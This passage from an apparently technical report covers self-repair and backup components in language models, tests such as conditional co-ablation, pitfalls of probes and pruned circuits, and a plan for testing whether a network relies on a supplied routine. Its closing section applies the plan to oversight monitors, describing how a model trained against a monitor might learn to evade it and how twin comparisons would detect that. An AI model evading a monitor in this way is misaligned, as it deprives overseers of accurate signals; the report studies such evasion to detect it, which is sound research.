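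Relaxed suppression therefore accounted for about a third of the repair, similar to the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found in the small version. This result shows that the known suppression heads can't explain most of the repair. It doesn't refute the broader account by Ahmad and colleagues, because the 0.51 may include counterweights that Gupta and colleagues did not class as suppression heads.

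They also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They damaged each model in a similar way, then held the responding components at their outputs from the intact model to see how much the responses had helped. The table shows how much the margin fell in three of the models.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | All responses allowed | Backups held | Backups and suppression heads held |
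|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired the damage completely and ended with a slightly larger margin. The largest repaired only about a third of it. One reason is that its suppression heads had less suppression to remove: normally about 5% of the margin, compared with 25% in the smallest model. Holding the largest model's backups at their intact outputs made the loss larger, so they were still protecting the answer. The task and the set of models are narrow, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that large models have the same spare capacity as small ones.

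Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair when they damaged heads without removing them. In the smallest Pythia model, they took ten heads and stored each weight in only 4 bits, rounding in a deliberately crude way. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. This was still an artificial kind of damage.

### Why training leaves spare routes

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, since Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would favour networks that can work without it. They call this natural dropout. Nobody has shown that components break often enough for this to matter.

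The backups may also be less redundant than they appear on a single task. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different jobs can overlap on a narrow subtask. The varied behaviour of the eight backups fits this explanation. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text the backups sometimes move names in the intact model. Such overlap would also explain how backups could form even if, as in the theory of competing routes, a working route leaves little error for another to learn from. A backup could learn to copy names on text where the name movers do little, and so be able to copy them when someone removes the name movers.

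Suppression may be useful in itself. A model's loss is high when it makes a confident mistake, and McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They also suggest that early layers may copy words too readily and that later heads learn to correct this. They present both ideas as speculation.

Gupta and colleagues found a pattern consistent with such a correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls. Across training checkpoints from four models, the size of this overshoot and the strength of suppression broadly rose and fell together. They didn't intervene in training, so they can't say whether the overshoot caused suppression to develop. If it did, self-repair would be a side effect of a correction that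 the intact model routinely makes.

*Iterative inference* is a more general explanation. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to make the same correction. The earliest one makes it, which changes the stream so that the later ones no longer respond. If someone removes that head, the next capable head receives the uncorrected stream and makes the correction, without any component needing to detect the damage.

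Rushing and Nanda report some evidence for this. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names, so the two groups probably respond to the same cue. They also added three times the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, as expected if its output also signals that the work is done.

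Other evidence doesn't fit iterative inference. Some heads responded to their own output by doing more instead of less. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token, although Singh and colleagues found many redundant induction heads in their small transformer. The heads that turn attention away from the repeated name belong to a chain of specific steps, which is hard to describe as repeated attempts at one job. Iterative inference may therefore explain self-repair for simple jobs that many heads can do, but not for every part of a model.

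Suppose Llama still prints the right products after someone sets the output of its supplied calculator to zero. Rescaling and relaxed suppression can raise the score of an answer that another part of the model has already computed, but neither can compute the product itself. Correct answers to many new problems would therefore be evidence that Llama has a second way to compute products, but they wouldn't show when it learned to do so.

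## How dependence can be measured

A network that still works after someone removes its supplied routine may or may not have been using that routine. A small example, made up for this report, shows which tests can tell these two cases apart.

Suppose a supplied routine r and a bypass b both give the correct answer, +1. A value of 0 means no signal, and −1 is the wrong answer. Four networks use the two routes differently:

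- Network A outputs r.
- Network B outputs b.
- Network C outputs the average of r and b.
- Network D outputs r, unless r is missing, in which case it outputs b.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove r | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swap r to −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing r alone cannot distinguish B, which never uses the routine, from D, which always uses it when it is available, because both still give the right answer. The swap does distinguish them, because only D follows the wrong value. Removing b alone cannot distinguish A from D. The Sidechannel Independence Score has the same weakness, since it removes only the side channel and would miss one that is used only as a backup.

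An experimenter can identify all four networks by both removing r and swapping r. Removing each route in turn would also work, but the experimenter would have to know where the bypass is, and it could be anywhere in the network, unlike the routine, whose location the designers chose.

Removing both routes together is a direct test for a backup. In A, B and C, the losses from removing each route separately add up to the loss from removing both, which is 1. In D, removing either route alone causes no loss, but removing both still causes a loss of 1. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is a milder case, in which the main and backup heads only partly overlap.

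Averages over many inputs can mislead. An average of 0.5 after removing r could come from C, or from a network that behaves like A on half of its inputs and like B on the other half. The results for individual inputs would show which.

### Conditional co-ablation

To remove both routes, someone first has to find the backup. Gong and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026). They ablate each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a main set of components S, and score it by how much its effect grows:

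growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S+u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z lists the model's scores for every possible next token. The subscript shows what the experimenter removed: nothing (0), the component u, the main set S, or both. E measures the size of a change in z as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every token's score by the same amount doesn't affect the prediction, and E is zero for such a change.

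We can apply this to the four networks, with r as the main set and the squared change in the output in place of E. In D, removing b has an effect of 0 while r works and 1 after r is removed, so b's growth is 1. Its growth is 0 in the other three, including C, where b supplies half of the answer throughout. The method therefore finds routes that become more important after a removal, but an ordinary ablation is needed to find a bypass that is already contributing.

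#### Why measurements on the intact model can fail

The proof that intact-model scores can miss a backup uses a model much like D. Its output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main set works and 0 after its removal. Compare b with a useless component n that has the same activation but no connection to the output. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating b or changing it slightly has no effect on the output. The same is true of n. The two components have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so no score computed from these can separate them. Once q is 0, the whole output depends on b.

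This proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup and to scores computed from one component at a time. Real backups are usually partly active, and comparing components can reveal them. One ranking of the heads in GPT-2 small used how closely the size of each head's output varied with that of the name movers. It identified the backups almost as well as the growth score did, without removing any components.

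#### Results on the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well the method distinguishes the eight known backup heads from GPT-2 small's 133 other heads, excluding the three name movers. The scores below are AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard importance score from the intact model | 0.665 |
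| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two states matters more than the exact measure of size. An approximate version that used gradients instead of ablations reached an AUC of 0.938 when it subtracted the intact-model score. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When the experimenters removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

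Because so few of the heads are backups, a ranking can have an AUC of 0.941 and still place many non-backups near the top. The eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included about six.

#### Limits of the method

Known backups were available for only one circuit in one small model. Researchers had identified those backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded, which is close to what the growth score measures. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues chose a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model. On that set, the AUC was 0.983 for the growth score and 0.444 for single ablation, so circularity doesn't explain the result. For other mechanisms in the same model, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of repair.

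The experimenter also has to specify the main set. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers, for example, lowered the AUC to 0.74. This is less of a problem for a supplied calculator, because its designers know exactly what to remove.

Testing candidates one at a time causes a more serious problem. Suppose a network has two backups and either can replace the routine. After the routine is gone, removing one backup does nothing because the other takes over, so both have a growth of zero. Singh and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a small transformer, and they warn that knocking out single heads can make useful ones look irrelevant. Their reverse test, which keeps only one head in a layer, avoids this problem.

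Growth also measures only the size of an effect, so a component that harms the answer more after the main set is removed would score as highly as one that helps. The experimenter needs a further test, such as holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model and checking whether the answer gets worse.

### Why probes can mislead

A probe can easily read information that cannot help a network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

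Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a similar network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on a network that had no reason to learn the quantity.

Deleting the information a probe reads is a better test of whether the network uses it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, amnesic probing, which removes the directions that carry a property from the network's activations and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The method's developers found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how important the property was to the task.

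*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities from these networks, including how deeply the brackets were nested and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

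Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Some activations in the middle layers influenced the answer even though a linear probe could hardly read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from activations that had no influence on the answer.

A probe may correctly decode information that affects a network's output and still point to the wrong parts of the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into many simpler features and looked for the ones that caused its true-or-false answers. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the features that best matched the probe's weights.

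For a calculator in a network's residual stream, a probe is more useful for finding a bypass than for showing that the network relies on the calculator. The experimenter can disable the calculator and use a probe to look for the correct product in later layers. If the probe finds the product on new problems, another part of the network probably computed it, though the network may not use the result. If the probe fails, the product may be absent or stored in a form the probe can't read.

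### Why pruned circuits can mislead

Another approach is to search for the smallest part of a network that can do a task on its own. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights were zero. For each of 20 simple programming tasks, they trained an on-off switch for every node (a single neuron or channel), rewarding low error and few active nodes. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation.

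The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Gao and colleagues also found that removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. The circuits were sufficient and necessary by these measures. Several were simple enough to explain step by step.

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) reproduced most of the main results and then tested whether such circuits match what the full model does. One task was to complete sentences with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit for this task that was more than 95% accurate and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The model is unlikely to have learned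 the nonsense rule, so the search probably built a new procedure out of existing parts.

Some nodes also changed function. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in a pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, whereas in the full model it attended specifically to the name.

The most relevant test for bypasses used sentences with two names, in which the last word had to be "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and on such sentences the full model was still right 81% of the time. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found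 a circuit that was accurate enough on the original examples. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, which shows that the search had found a shortcut the full model was not relying on.

Drori's results show that a small, understandable and accurate circuit may not be the one the network uses. They do not apply directly to the original circuits, because Drori used zero ablation while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. They are also not evidence against training models with sparse weights.

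Other methods for simplifying a network can have similar faults. Cross-layer transcoders, for example, are trained to approximate a model's MLP layers with more interpretable features. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), they can replace a computation that takes several steps with a sum of direct, one-step connections that gives the same answers. A network that uses a supplied routine could then appear to bypass it.

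For this reason, a search for a circuit that bypasses a calculator needs a control. The experimenter could run the same search for a made-up operation that the model never learned. If that search also finds an accurate circuit of similar size, finding one for real arithmetic is weak evidence about how the model does arithmetic.

### Why the replacement value matters

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had around 100 nodes instead of 10.

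The four networks show how the choice can change a conclusion. Suppose the correct answer is +1 for 80% of inputs and −1 for the rest, so r averages 0.6. The table gives the outputs for an input whose correct answer is +1. Network D switches to its backup only when r is exactly 0.

| Replacement for r | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
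| Value from a random input, averaged over draws | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Replacing the routine's output with zeros makes D look like B, which ignores the routine, while the other replacements make D look like A, which has no backup. Using the average as the replacement also makes A's dependence easy to miss. If the experimenter counts any positive output as +1, A still gets 80% of all inputs right after losing the only route it uses. A test set in which each answer is equally common avoids this problem.

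Few real components switch as abruptly as D does. Ahmad and colleagues treat zero, average and random replacements as different doses of one intervention, and most of the GPT-2 backups they tested responded gradually. The growth score's AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement, while ablating single heads in the intact model gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753. The most useful precaution is to repeat a test with several replacement values and treat a conclusion that depends on only one of them as uncertain.

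The final normalisation layer also helps pruned circuits, because its rescaling can make a weak signal for the right answer strong enough to produce that answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. These circuits generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction is not sufficient.

Swap tests avoid many unnatural values because the replacement comes from a real input, but they can test only what differs between the two inputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of two programs that use the same variable name, where swapping activations would not reveal the part of the model that copies the name. Similarly, swapping between two addition problems can't show whether the calculator's choice of operation matters.

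### A test plan for a supplied routine

No published study of a supplied routine appears to have combined all of these tests. The plan below starts with two networks that differ only in whether they had the routine during training.

| Step | Result that suggests reliance | Result that suggests a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the routine and compare with a twin trained without it | Much worse than the twin | About as good as the twin |
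| Test inputs that the twin gets wrong | Correct answers | The twin's wrong answers |
| Swap the routine's output | The predicted new answer | The original answer |
| Remove the routine and the suspected bypass together | No more damage than removing the routine alone | Much more damage than removing the routine alone |
| Repeat the tests during training | Performance without the routine stays poor | Performance without the routine improves |
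| Retrain briefly without the routine | Recovery about as slow as learning from scratch | Much faster recovery |

**Twin networks.** The twins should have the same starting weights, the same data in the same order, and the same number of trainable weights. One way to summarise the comparison is

(accuracy with the routine disabled − guessing) / (twin's accuracy − guessing)

If guessing gives 0%, the twin gets 80% right, and the first network gets 20% right with its calculator disabled, the result is 25%, which means the calculator prevented most of the learning that would have happened without it. The figure may understate the bypass, because disabling the calculator can also disrupt the rest of the network. Several pairs of twins are needed because networks with different starting weights can learn different circuits.

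**Inputs on which the routes disagree.** Problems the twin gets wrong are good test inputs because its mistakes show how a learned bypass might fail. Suppose the twin answers 26,774 to 837 × 32, when the correct answer is 26,784. If the network with the calculator also answers 26,774, it has probably learned a similar bypass. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the network uses the calculator, because the two networks may have learned different bypasses. Designers can also use problems harder than any in training, but they should check that the calculator still receives the right numbers.

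**Swaps.** The experimenter should write down the predicted answer before each swap and report how often the network gives that answer, the original answer or something else. If many answers are neither predicted nor original, two routes may be interfering or the routine's function may have changed. Some swaps should use values close to the correct one, because a network might follow a calculator that is slightly wrong but ignore an answer with far too many digits, making it look more independent than it normally is. The experimenter should also record what the calculator receives, because a swap can't detect a network that computes the product itself and only passes it through the calculator.

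**Joint removal.** Conditional co-ablation, with the routine as the main set, can supply candidates for the bypass. The experimenter should also remove candidates in groups, to catch backups that can replace each other. A large drop in performance when the routine and the candidates are removed together is convincing only if removing the routine with equally many random components does much less damage, and if the network can still do unrelated tasks after the candidates are removed. Otherwise the experimenter may have removed something that every task needs, such as the part that reads numbers.

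**Checks during training.** A single test at the end of training can miss earlier changes in how much a network relies on a routine. In Singh and colleagues' transformer, the first layer's direct contribution to the output helped early in training, but removing it from the finished network lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Designers of a calculator should therefore run the removal and swap tests at regular checkpoints. If accuracy with the calculator disabled rises while normal accuracy stays the same, a bypass is forming, and swap tests would show whether the bypass has begun to affect the answers. If swaps change the answer more often during training, the network is relying on the calculator more.

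**Brief retraining** can reveal a bypass that removing the routine disrupted. The experimenter continues training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the routine and one without it, on identical batches of data, and repeats this with several different sequences of batches. Truong used paired runs like these to measure how small transformers responded to a temporary increase in weight decay. Differences between checkpoints were highly reproducible after 500 steps (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but less so over longer periods. Measurements should therefore start soon after the removal.

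A network may recover quickly without having had a complete bypass. It may already have been good at finding the numbers for the calculator, which would help it learn to multiply. To test this, the experimenter could also train it on an operation that neither the calculator nor the earlier training included. If the network learns that operation just as fast, its head start probably came from finding the numbers rather than from a hidden multiplication circuit.

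### Changes to the plan for a monitor

The same tests apply to a model that receives the monitor's verdict and revises its answer. The experimenter can swap the verdicts, so that the monitor flags a correct answer and passes a false one. A model that relies on the monitor will revise the correct answer and keep the false one, while a model that checks facts by itself will often do the opposite.

If a monitor only contributed to the training score, switching it off after training does not change the model's behaviour. To test such a monitor, the twin should be trained without its score, and an independent judge, such as a careful human reviewer, should assess both models. If the monitor worked, the judge will find the unwanted behaviour less often in the model trained with it. If only the monitor's own score improves, the model has learned a way around the monitor.

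Cases where the monitor and the judge disagree are especially useful. If the monitor missed 20% of the twin's falsehoods but 80% of those from the model trained against it, that would be strong evidence that the trained model had learned to evade the monitor, particularly if it produced as many falsehoods as the twin. The comparison needs the twin because a monitor can become less accurate even after training that never used it. Repeating the comparison at checkpoints would show when the monitor's score and the judge's assessment begin to diverge.

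The main test for dependence on a filter that blocks bad outputs is to switch the filter off and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it. If the model trained with the filter behaves worse, it has come to depend on the filter for restraint. Briefly retraining a model without its filter or training score can show whether a behaviour was absent or only suppressed. The retrained model should be compared with one that never learned the behaviour. If it learns the behaviour much faster under the same training, it had probably kept much of the ability.
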